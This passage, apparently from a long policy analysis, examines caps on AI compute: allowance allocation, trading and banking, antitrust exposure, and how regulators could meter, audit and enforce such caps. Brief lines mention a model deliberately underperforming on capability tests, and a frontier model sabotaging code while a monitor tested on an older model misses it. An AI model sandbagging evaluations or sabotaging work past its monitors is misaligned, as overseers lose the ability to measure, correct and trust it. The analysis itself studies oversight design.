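The auction solves the baseline problem only among companies. Countries would still have to agree on national caps, which the reviewer expects to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit on robots would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. If each country's cap started at its existing stock and quadrupled every year, one extra robot before the signing would raise its cap by 64 three years later. The reviewer would leave robots out of the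 main deal for a year or two.

### A percentage needs no history

A limit on the share of a firm's compute that goes to research needs no base year, so no firm has to prove what it did in 2025. Suppose the limit is 5%, as Lifland and colleagues suggest for capability research. If A owns 600 units of compute, it may use 30 for capability research, and C, with 100 units, may use five. D may also use five as soon as it has built 100 units.

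But if A doubles its fleet to 1,200 units, it is allowed to do twice as much capability research. The rule doesn't limit the industry's total research, and as long as the fleets stay in the same proportion, it lets A do six times as much research as C. If A and B merged, they could combine their research into a single programme of 45 units.

Whether A will enlarge its fleet to gain capability research depends on what it earns from the other units. To gain one unit for capability research, it has to add 20, because under the same proposal 14 of them must serve customers and five must go to published safety research. Suppose each unit costs $10 a year and customers pay $9 for it. The 20 units cost $200 and bring in $126, so the extra research unit costs A $74 instead of $10, which is a strong deterrent. If customers pay $15, the 20 units bring in $210, and A makes a profit while its research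 grows. A percentage limit is therefore weakest during a boom, when fleets are already growing fastest.

A law could add a fixed ceiling, so that each developer may use 5% of its fleet or 30 units, whichever is lower. Because the ceiling is the same for everyone, it doesn't require records of past use either. It would hold A at its present level without affecting C or D, but it would bring back the incentive to split into several companies.

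The law would also have to define which chips count as part of a firm's fleet. Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, and some cloud companies develop AI themselves. If a cloud company could count the 1,000 units it rents to others, it would gain 50 units of capability research without serving any customers of its own models. The law could prevent this by counting rented chips only towards the firm that uses them.

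### Trading, saving and holding allowances

Once firms have their allowances, the regulator has to decide whether firms may sell them, whether they may save them for later (economists call this banking), and whether to limit how many a firm can hold. The right choices depend on the aim of the cap.

| Aim | Trading | Saving for later years | Limit on one firm's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving energy | Allow | Allow, perhaps up to a maximum | Loose, to prevent hoarding |
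| Slowing capability gains | Bar the leading developers from buying | Bar, or shrink the savings every year | Strict |
| Rationing scarce capacity | Allow for the same hours | Allow very little | Moderate |

Trading moves computing to the firms that value it most. If giving up a unit would cost firm A $5 and firm C only $2, both gain when C sells a unit to A for $3, and total use stays at 800 units. If the aim is to save energy, it doesn't matter which firm uses the units, and trading lets the industry meet the cap at the lowest cost.

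Now suppose the 800 units limit capability research, and the regulator has grandfathered them. A starts with 480 allowances and buys all 80 of C's and half of B's 240, which brings it to 680. The industry does 20% less research than before the cap, but A, the leading developer, does 13% more. If the danger comes from whoever is furthest ahead, this cap has increased it.

Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, finds it puzzling that environmental law allows trading in almost anything, while trading is rare elsewhere, apart from isolated cases such as taxi licences, liquor licences and airport landing slots. There is a good reason to treat AI caps, at least, differently from environmental caps, because the danger of a unit of research depends on who does it.

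If trading were banned completely under equal shares, C might leave half of its 200 allowances unused while A turned customers away. A one-way rule would keep some of the benefit of trading by letting the leading developers sell allowances but not buy them. The regulator would have to treat research contracts as sales of allowances, or A could pay C to run A's experiments.

Saving raises a similar problem over time. Suppose A receives 480 research allowances a year, uses 400 for three years and saves the rest. In the fourth year it can use 720, more than the 600 it used before the cap. Better algorithms would add to this burst. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an allowance saved for two years supports as much research as nine did when A saved it. A regulator could offset the efficiency gain by cancelling two-thirds of each firm's savings every year, but letting unused allowances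 expire would be simpler.

Saving allowances is much less of a concern for emissions, because a tonne released next year does roughly the same damage as one released now. Saving also helps prevent a price collapse like the one in Europe's first trading period, but it carries over any surplus from a cap that was too loose, which is a reason to limit how much can be saved. Saving is of little use for rationing busy hours, because chips left idle at night don't help at peak times. Borrowing from future years is riskier than saving under any of these caps, because a firm that has used up next year's allowances has a strong reason to lobby for a looser cap.

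A limit on holdings restrains the leader whether it gets its allowances free, at auction or by trading. If no firm could hold more than 40% of the total, A could hold at most 320 allowances. In the auction described earlier, A would win 320 instead of 500, C would get the 100 it wanted, and 80 would go unsold unless somebody made a lower bid. A government that wanted to slow research could cancel those 80. Under an energy cap, the same limit could force A to turn customers away without saving any energy, because other firms might buy the allowances A could no longer hold.

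## Effects on investment and competition

Most firms under a cap have already paid for their chips, however the regulator divides the cap among them. Some will lose money on chips they are no longer allowed to run. Others may gain, because a cap makes computing scarce, which raises its price.

### Chips already bought and chips still to order

Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100s, which it bought at $30,000 each, the price Bornstein and Bedi give. If the chips last five years, they cost the company $60 million a year. Each is busy 80% of the time, or about 7,000 hours a year, so the company sells 70 million chip-hours a year. For each chip-hour, customers pay $2, and the company spends $0.20 on electricity and other running costs.

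A cap now limits the company to 63 million chip-hours, a cut of 10%. In effect, the company has spent $30 million on 1,000 chips it can't use. If prices stay the same, it also loses $1.80 on each of the 7 million hours it can no longer sell, or $12.6 million a year.

The company will still run its chips up to the limit, because it has already paid for them and gains from serving any customer who pays more than $0.20 an hour. A firm that hasn't bought chips yet also has to recover their purchase price, about $0.86 an hour, so it will order them only if it expects to earn more than $1.06. A cap therefore reduces orders for new chips long before it leads anyone to scrap old ones.

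Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported. If a tenth of everything bought with the planned $725 billion stood idle permanently, the companies would waste $72.5 billion. A 10% cut in computing would probably waste less, because the total includes land, buildings and warehouses they could use for other purposes.

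But a cap that froze computing at this year's level could waste far more. If the industry's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning forecast, and companies have already received next year's chips, about three-quarters of the fleet would be idle. With enough warning, companies could cancel most of those orders, but not a half-built data centre or a long contract for power. According to an opinion piece on the Korean news site OhmyNews, Anthropic's listing documents show that it owes more than $100 billion for computing and data centres. Anthropic would have to pay that even if a cap kept it from using the machines.

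A long notice period reduces this waste, and firms can't use it to inflate their baselines if the base period is already over.

### How a limit becomes an asset

An industry-wide cap makes customers compete for fewer chip-hours. If this raises the price from $2 to $2.50, the company earns $2.30 on each of its 63 million hours, or $145 million a year before it pays for its chips, compared with $126 million without the cap. It would earn the same as without the cap at a price of $2.20, so it gains if a 10% cut in supply raises the price by more than 10%. That can happen when customers have few substitutes. A cartel also profits by restricting supply, but its members are tempted to cheat, whereas the government would punish any company that exceeded the cap.

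The profit now comes from the allowances instead of the chips. Every data centre has idle machines, so nobody will pay much to rent one, but a firm with one more allowance could switch on a chip and earn $2.30. If firms can trade, the price of an allowance will rise to about that level. A firm that received its allowances for free gets:

windfall = number of allowances × price of one allowance

This company's free allowances are worth 63 million × $2.30, or $145 million, which is all of its profit. Its net gain is only $19 million, because its chips earned $126 million before allowances were required. If the government auctioned every allowance instead, the company would pay the $145 million and its chips would earn nothing. Companies that own many chips will therefore lobby hard for free allowances, and they have a reasonable case for some compensation. Getting 87% of its allowances free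 would leave this company as well off as before.

The case weakens as the chips wear out. Once firms need new ones, the price of an allowance falls to what is left of the customer's payment after covering chips and electricity, or $1.44 if customers still pay $2.50. If the company still gets all its allowances free, it collects about $91 million a year for having been in business before the cap. An entrant with identical costs has to buy an allowance for every hour and only breaks even.

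The entrant may still be able to compete, because the older company also gives up $1.44 whenever it uses an allowance it could have sold. But the older company has an extra $91 million a year, which it can spend on research or use to survive a price war.

### Power over the allowance market

The discussion so far has assumed that no firm is big enough to affect the price of allowances. Robert Hahn's *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) examines what happens when one firm can.

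Suppose a large developer has 200 spare allowances. It can sell 100 of them to smaller rivals at $5 each, or all 200 at $3 each. Each allowance it keeps supports $2 of work. Selling all 200 brings in $600, while selling 100 brings in $500 and leaves enough allowances for $200 of work, for a total of $700. The developer therefore sells only 100, although its rivals would have paid $3 each for the rest, which are worth only $2 each to the developer. A large buyer, in turn, buys too few allowances, to keep the price down.

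In Hahn's model, this waste disappears only if the dominant firm starts with exactly as many allowances as it will use. The initial allocation therefore affects who makes the cuts, unlike in Montgomery's theorem, which assumes that no firm can influence the price. A regulator can weaken a dominant seller by holding back part of the total for frequent auctions. It can also require firms to put their spare allowances into those auctions and then return the proceeds to them.

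A firm might also buy allowances just to keep them from a rival. If a start-up needs 100 allowances to launch a service that would reduce a large developer's profit by $1,000 a year, the developer could pay up to $10 for each allowance and leave them unused. The start-up couldn't match that price if it would earn only $6 from each. The most direct remedy is to limit how many allowances a firm can hold. Making unused allowances expire each year also helps, because the developer would have to keep buying new ones. If the cap is meant to slow research, hoarding harms competition but doesn't defeat the cap's purpose, because unused allowances mean less research.

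A firm that can't buy enough allowances can buy a company that has them. Suppose a small developer's business is worth $200, and it receives 100 free allowances a year, worth $3 each to a larger rival. The rival could pay $300 for the developer, close the business and recover its money within a year. A holding limit can prevent this only if it counts the allowances of all companies under the same owner. The law could also move a company's allowances into the entrants' reserve when the company is sold, though that would make a struggling company harder to rescue. Competition authorities can block the purchase too, but an authority that looked only at sales might see no reason to.

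### Whether leading laboratories want limits for protection

Incumbents can profit from a limit, and critics suspect that this is why they ask for one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. It was also preparing to list its shares and had made a profit two quarters in a row. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Gomez, of Cohere, called Amodei's plan the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules.

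The critics' best argument is that fixed compliance costs would weigh most heavily on small companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* contends that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with the proposed rules. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That $200 million a year is about 0.25% of the $81 billion share offering that Tech Trenches describes. For a start-up that had raised $500 million, the same contract would take 40% of that sum every year. A start-up could probably manage with a smaller contract, but some legal and testing costs are no lower for small companies.

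A cap that applies only to training runs or fleets at the frontier does not limit a start-up until it reaches the frontier. The cap then limits the start-up just as it becomes able to overtake the leaders, who keep any customers and data they gained before the cap.

Amodei replies that rules should spare small companies. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly insisted on reducing the hurdles for firms behind the frontier, and Tech Trenches confirms that the law he outlined in November would apply only to laboratories at or near the frontier. But OhmyNews reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic's lobbyists of pushing for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although frontier models now take about 10^27. Sacks adds that a start-up that fine-tuned an open model of that size would presumably take on all the same duties.

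This dispute is easier to settle than one about motives because it depends on the text of a bill. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP with no other test would cover many models well behind the frontier. A higher threshold combined with a revenue test, as in one American draft, would exempt most start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed reviewing its thresholds at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability. The review would protect small firms only if the regulator raised the threshold as ordinary models passed it.

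The laboratories also say that caution has cost them money. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches, a harsh critic, accepts that the company probably did delay its next model, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it notes that Anthropic kept launching products on schedule, and that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. An index was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy. The Times of Israel reports that OpenAI has put off its own listing this year while it works on safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic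 sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

These costs are evidence against the charge that the warnings are only marketing. They don't show that a particular cap would be fair to competitors, because a company can sincerely fear its own technology and still favour the version of a rule that suits it best.

### Equal rules for unequal firms

A compute rule can affect firms very differently even if it sets the same percentages for all of them. Lifland and colleagues claim that such a rule treats all leading companies equally, which is true of its wording. The table applies their proposed split of 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for capability research to three invented companies.

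| Company | Units owned | Customers now | Safety now | Capability research now | Capability research allowed | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service firm | 1,000 | 750 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 75% |
| Research firm | 1,000 | 300 | 50 | 650 | 50 | 92% |
| Start-up without a product | 100 | 0 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 95% |

These cuts are optimistic because they assume the research firm can find customers for another 400 units and the start-up for 70. If the research firm can't find any new customers, its existing 300 units of customer service must still make up at least 70% of the compute it uses. It can then run only about 429 units, including 21 for capability research, and has to leave 571 idle. A start-up with no customers couldn't do any capability research.

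The service firm keeps most of its revenue. manton (2026) made a similar point in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* when Anthropic first raised the idea of a pause, calling it "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in. The service firm's one new threat is that the research firm could offer its 400 spare units to the public at low prices, which would force the service firm to cut its own prices.

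Exempting small fleets would help the start-up but not the research firm. The regulator could help the research firm by basing each company's research limit on its past mix of work, but that would be grandfathering again.

### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

Supporters of caps sometimes argue that the lost computing won't matter much because firms will learn to use what they have more efficiently. Bornstein and Bedi's main evidence is DeepSeek. After the United States began restricting chip exports to China in 2022, the company developed models that performed about as well as leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. The models used a design called mixture of experts, in which only a few parts of the model work on each token, and compressed what they stored about earlier text. Bornstein and Bedi reason that if a severe shortage produced these gains, a mild and predictable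 incentive could push the whole industry towards efficiency.

There are several reasons to doubt that the shortage was the cause. Developers with plenty of chips were becoming more efficient too. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, partly because doing so saves money on electricity and water. Google researchers had also published a large mixture-of-experts model in 2017, five years before the controls. When the compute needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, a company that matches a year-old model with a third of the compute is only keeping up with the trend.

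DeepSeek's shortage was also milder than the story suggests. According to its technical report, it trained V3, the model behind R1, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, a chip designed to comply with the first export rules. Chinese developers also didn't have to find every improvement themselves. Lifland and colleagues attribute much of China's progress to algorithms discovered in America and to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a cap covered every leading developer, they would have no one ahead of them to copy from.

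The evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months, so Chinese companies have stayed close with fewer chips. But the requests for export licences and Moonshot AI's cancelled lease suggest that better algorithms haven't made chips unnecessary. Better algorithms may even increase demand for chips, because each chip can then do more useful work.

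If scarcity does produce efficiency, an energy cap would be less burdensome, because customers would get the same service for less electricity, but a cap on research would be harder to maintain, because the regulator would have to tighten it even faster.

### Moving abroad and competing with China

A firm can also escape a national cap by computing in another country. Bornstein and Bedi raise this objection to a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres. If an H100 and its cooling draw one kilowatt while the chip is busy, the tax would cost about $364 a year, compared with $6,000 for the chip itself. That would hardly justify moving machines that are already running, though it might lead a company to build its next data centre elsewhere. The 10% cap in the earlier example would cost $1,260 per chip if prices didn't rise, which is a much stronger reason to leave.

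Free allowances discourage a firm from moving abroad only if it would lose them by leaving. The regulator could instead count a company's computing worldwide, so that it would gain nothing by moving chips abroad, but foreign rivals could then take its customers. To prevent that, the law could require foreign providers to hold allowances for the requests they answer from domestic customers. This works only for inference, because there is no reliable record of how much research went into a finished model imported from abroad.

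The main worry about capping research is competition from China. According to The Indian Express, Amodei opposes an American slowdown that leaves Chinese laboratories free to advance. He would keep restricting chip exports and act against smuggling, model theft and Chinese access to data centres overseas. He argues that if the United States widened its lead over the next three to five years, both countries would have more room to negotiate limits.

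Lifland and colleagues are more willing for the United States to start alone. They estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. This is longer than the current gap because Chinese developers would have less to copy. The United States could use part of that time and speed up again if China came close. Slowing down while improving security might increase the lead, since China could steal less. The one-year estimate is the weak point of this plan. If China needs only five months, a government that plans to stop for nine will discover the error after China has caught up.

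Chinese state media have treated the idea as a way to hold China back. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily described the proposed agreement as a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. This reaction isn't surprising, since Amodei's plan does aim to widen the American lead, but the reaction will make the later negotiations harder.

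### Why rivals need legal cover

Companies could agree on limits without waiting for Congress, but in the United States that might be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they normally condemn a plain agreement between competitors to limit output, regardless of their reasons. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat a coordinated pause this way. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* includes limits on training compute among the kinds of coordination that raise this problem.

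A safety motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI developers could argue that their risks are far greater and fall on people who are not their customers, but they would owe three times the damages if they lost.

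The legal risk depends on how firm the agreement is. Felstead sees little danger if each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause, and the most danger if the laboratories sign a contract with each other. It is easier to defend an intermediate design, in which each laboratory contracts separately with a common auditor who can trigger a pause. But the commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause reliable are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

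In September four customers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they rely largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other companies endorsed it. The claim remains unproven, and public agreement with an essay is much weaker evidence than a contract.

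Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. His chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety without a waiver. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

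Altman and Amodei can both be right because they are partly talking about different things. Two laboratories that share a method for catching a misbehaving model aren't restricting output, but they probably would be if they promised each other to use no more than 500 units of compute for research. Altman's point gives them no protection in that second case. Holland & Knight adds that existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

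A cap imposed by Congress would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. It could still raise prices as much as a private agreement would. If the government sold the allowances, the public would at least receive the money that a cartel's members would have kept.

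## Measuring use and enforcing the limit

Once Congress has passed a cap, a regulator has to check that companies obey it, and most of the evidence is in the companies' own files. The regulator needs to know who holds the chips, how much computing each company did in the past and how much it does now. Under some caps, it must also judge what the computing was for.

| Limit on | What an inspector has to see | What remains hard to check |
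|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Sales records, serial numbers and the chips themselves | Chips that nobody registered |
| Total computing per year | Logs of every job, or power readings | How many operations the chips did per kilowatt-hour |
| Size of one training run | Which chips worked on a model, and for how long | Whether separate jobs belong to the same model |
| Share of compute serving customers | Total computing, customer accounts and payments | Whether a customer is really independent |
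| Share of compute spent on capability research | Total computing and the content of research jobs | What the work was for |
| Age of the models that do research | When each model finished training, and which jobs used it | Whether an update counts as a new model |
| Measured capability | Unreleased models | Whether the developer trained a model to do badly on the test |

### Registering chips

A register is probably the easiest part to set up, because few companies make advanced AI chips. The manufacturer could record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and later owners would report where the chip is and who uses it. The regulator could then compare the register with the manufacturers' sales:

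chips unaccounted for = chips sold − chips registered − chips scrapped

If manufacturers have sold a million chips, the register lists 940,000 and owners have scrapped 30,000, then 30,000 are missing. How serious this is depends on the cap. At half their top speed, 30,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about nine hours, but would need more than a year to reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP.

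### Verifying the baseline

If allowances depend on past use, companies gain by overstating that use, and they hold most of the records. The register allows a rough check of their claims. A fleet of 10,000 H100s running at top speed all year would perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations. If a company with that fleet claims 5 × 10^26, it is claiming 79% utilisation, which is implausibly high for a whole fleet over a whole year.

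The regulator has to measure use the same way before and after the cap begins. Suppose a company's chips could have done 100 units of computing in the base year, but they averaged 40% of their top speed and did only 40. The company reports 100 units as its baseline. If the regulator gives it allowances for 90% of that baseline and then counts actual operations, the company can raise its computing from 40 units to 90 and still comply.

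A baseline for research compute is harder to verify than one for total compute. Electricity bills don't show how a company divided its compute, and a list of its products leaves out models it never released. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR's November report on Anthropic mentioned three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, and a fourth from 2022. An outsider who added up the compute behind Anthropic's released models would have missed all four.

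Employees' estimates cannot replace logs. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but that METR considered the answers very weak evidence. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May about a staff survey that Anthropic used to assess the risks of automated research. It criticised the survey's sample size and framing, among other things, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

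A legislature that might want a research baseline later could require developers to keep their job logs now. Otherwise auditors may have to reconstruct old projects with the help of people who have left the company.

### A delay measured against a private plan

When a company says it has done less than it planned, outsiders also need to know what the plan was. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei says Anthropic's pretraining delay is "at least six weeks, from November to January". Anthropic had already stated in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October and quoted by Tech Trenches, that it had "recently" chosen to postpone pretraining a new frontier base model "for more than a month".

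These statements are compatible, and Tech Trenches treats them as describing the same delay, but they leave its length open. It might be six weeks, if the run moved from late November to early January, or 13, if it moved from 1 November to 31 January. The reasons given also differ slightly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in the prospectus it wanted better protection against theft of its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In his post announcing the essay, which Common Dreams reproduces, Amodei also mentioned alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. He ruled out a security incident as the cause, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

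The prospectus was also a poor guide to what Anthropic would do next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets it to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei presented voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken alone.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. To verify the delay, an auditor would need a dated plan that the company had given to someone else in advance, and job logs showing that the run had not started. Even these records would not prove that the plan was realistic, because a developer that expects credit for delays could schedule a run for November while knowing that the run won't be ready until January.

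The auditor should also ask how Anthropic used the chips in the meantime. If it used them for other capability research, it may have changed the order of its work more than the amount. Some of its other claims are easier to check. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical employees have moved to alignment, security and monitoring work, with more than 100 to follow. Payroll and project records would show whether those moves happened.

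### Metering use

The most detailed record of a company's computing comes from the software that assigns jobs to its chips. The company controls that software, so an inspector needs a second source, such as a power meter.

Suppose a developer reports that its 10,000 H100s were busy half the time. Including cooling, each chip draws one kilowatt when busy and, say, 0.2 kilowatts when idle, so the site should average 6 megawatts. If the site's power meter shows an average of 8 megawatts, the chips were probably busy about 75% of the time. The meter is less useful for counting operations, because a job that reaches 50% of a chip's top speed does two-thirds more computing than one that reaches 30%, but may not draw much more power.

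Small measurement errors matter most under a limit on research. If a developer with 1,000 units of compute may use 50 for capability work, another 50 unrecorded units would double that work but add only 5% to the developer's total, an increase that a power meter would easily miss.

Inspectors have several other ways to check a company's reports.

| Means | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 | Privacy cost |
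|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' reports | Who rented chips, how many and for how long | Providers have billing records, but a law would have to require regular reports | Low, since bills reveal spending but not content |
| Embedded auditors | What jobs were for | Small teams already work with Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly on safety | High, since auditors see internal plans and perhaps customer data |
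| Whistleblowers | False labels, hidden sites, secret instructions | Available now, if the law protects them | Low for customers, but employees risk their careers |
| Hardware or network taps that report use | How much computing happens, and how a company divides it | Needs more development | Possibly high, since taps could expose users' messages |
| Hardware that limits connections | Whether chips can form a large cluster | Needs new or modified chips | Low, since it doesn't have to report anything |

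Cloud reports don't cover chips that a developer owns, and a cloud company that also develops AI would be reporting on itself.

Hardware that limits connections would refuse to exchange data quickly with more than a set number of other chips. The largest training runs need thousands of chips in constant contact, so this would block them but let small groups of chips run normally. It would suit a rule like MIRI's 16-chip limit. It couldn't enforce a limit on research, because a large cluster may be serving customers rather than doing research.

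Lifland and colleagues want governments and companies to develop hardware checks for international agreements, but think embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough within one country. They also suggest two kinds of software evidence. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, can certify which program it ran. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the data. A company would find it hard to defeat either without physically tampering with its own machines, and they consider such tampering unlikely.

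### Deciding what the work was for

None of these technical measures shows whether a job was safety research or capability research. For example, training a model to notice mistakes in its own reasoning may make it safer by reducing dangerous errors, but it also makes the model better at designing its successor. The company will always know more about such mixed work than the regulator.

The publication rule that Lifland and colleagues propose makes a false label less profitable. Suppose an experiment costs $30 million, and its result is worth $100 million to the company if rivals don't have it but $20 million if they do. A company that falsely labelled the experiment as safety research would gain $70 million if it could keep the result secret, but lose $10 million if it had to publish. Under the rule, the auditor mostly has to check that the company published what it ran, which takes much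 less judgement than deciding what the work was for.

Publication is a weaker deterrent when a discovery helps only the company that made it. A better way to train a developer's own unusual model might still be worth $60 million after publication, because rivals use other designs. The exemption for code that reveals a model's design may cover many such discoveries. Lifland and colleagues would give auditors the complete records and tell them to make sure companies publish any capability progress.

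The main drawback of publication is that it can push safety research away from a company's best models, which can make the results misleading. Suppose a team wants to test whether a monitor would catch the company's newest model sabotaging code. The best test would use that model inside the company's production system, but publishing the test might reveal how both work. The team may test an older public model instead, and the monitor could catch that model but miss sabotage by the new one. Auditors could allow exceptions to publication, but each exception gives the company another chance to hide capability work.

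Lifland and colleagues consider another approach competitive with theirs. Companies would keep their safety research private, while auditors confirmed its purpose and estimated how much it would improve the company's models. The regulator would adjust the required share of safety compute based on those estimates. Researchers could keep working on the newest systems, but enforcement would again depend on the auditors' judgement.

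### Auditors and whistleblowers

Written reports are a weak basis for any of these judgements. thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined developer couldn't easily game. Auditors inside the company can compare what it reports with what it does.

Anthropic began giving outsiders this kind of access in autumn 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

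Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to auditors. An auditor enforcing a 70% minimum for customer service would have to do so without customer data, perhaps by matching anonymous accounts with payments. An auditor enforcing publication would probably need to see the model architecture to judge whether a company had a good reason to withhold its code.

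OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

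These evaluators mainly study risks and safeguards, but METR's earlier review of Anthropic suggests that evaluators with inside access could check compute too. Over 11 weeks, METR saw data on training and compute and interviewed staff. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's faster progress. Others can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded this drawback but argued that the details could help other developers speed up. A legal cap could reduce this conflict between openness and secrecy if the regulator received the full evidence and the public a redacted version.

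In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier lab because they would spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. That is a serious problem for a general review of risk, but checking compute shares is a narrower task because auditors can check a random sample of jobs.

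Suppose 3% of a company's compute carries a false label and auditors inspect 100 jobs, with larger jobs more likely to come up in proportion to their compute. The chance that they pick at least one mislabelled job is:

1 − 0.97^100 = 95%

If they recognise only half of the false labels they see, the chance of finding one falls to 78%. Picking jobs regardless of size would work less well, because a few very large jobs may use most of the compute.

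Auditors have to be independent, but Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own. A regulator could assign auditors and charge the companies for them. Lifland and colleagues also mention using a government agency or representatives of other AI companies as auditors. The agency might need an act of Congress before it could compel audits. Competitors would look hard for violations, but they would also learn the audited company's secrets.

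Any extra insider increases the risk of theft. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that people might apply for jobs under false identities to get its information, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lifland and colleagues suggest using AI systems for sensitive checks, since an operator can wipe the systems' memories afterwards. The regulator would have to trust the AI system, which is a problem if the inspected company built it.

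Employees can tell a regulator about things auditors don't know to look for, such as an instruction to mislabel jobs. Lifland and colleagues think whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify compute shares if penalties were harsh. If 50 employees know about a violation and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only five know, it is less than 10%. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer employees may know enough to report anything, so whistleblowing could become less reliable as the cap becomes more important.

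### Compute that nobody declares

Auditors and meters cover only the facilities that a regulator knows about. Lifland and colleagues use the term "dark compute" for unmonitored computing capacity outside an international agreement. It could include smuggled chips or a secret government data centre. If two countries agree to use no more than 50 units each for research, but either could hide another 30, a country that complies has to consider that its rival may be using 80.

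A national law can require companies to declare all the chips they own or rent anywhere in the world, but the country's inspectors can't enter a foreign site without permission. They can still compare manufacturers' sales with customs records and unusual electricity demand. Ten thousand busy H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and that much demand is hard to conceal for long, but a hundred of them use no more power than a few dozen homes do.

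Chips could also help verify their own location. According to thezvi, Amodei has asked Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. These checks would help find smuggled chips but wouldn't show what they were being used for. They are also much easier to build into new chips than to add to chips that have already disappeared, which may remain useful for years. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues want governments to limit dark compute now, before they negotiate an agreement.

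### How large a penalty has to be

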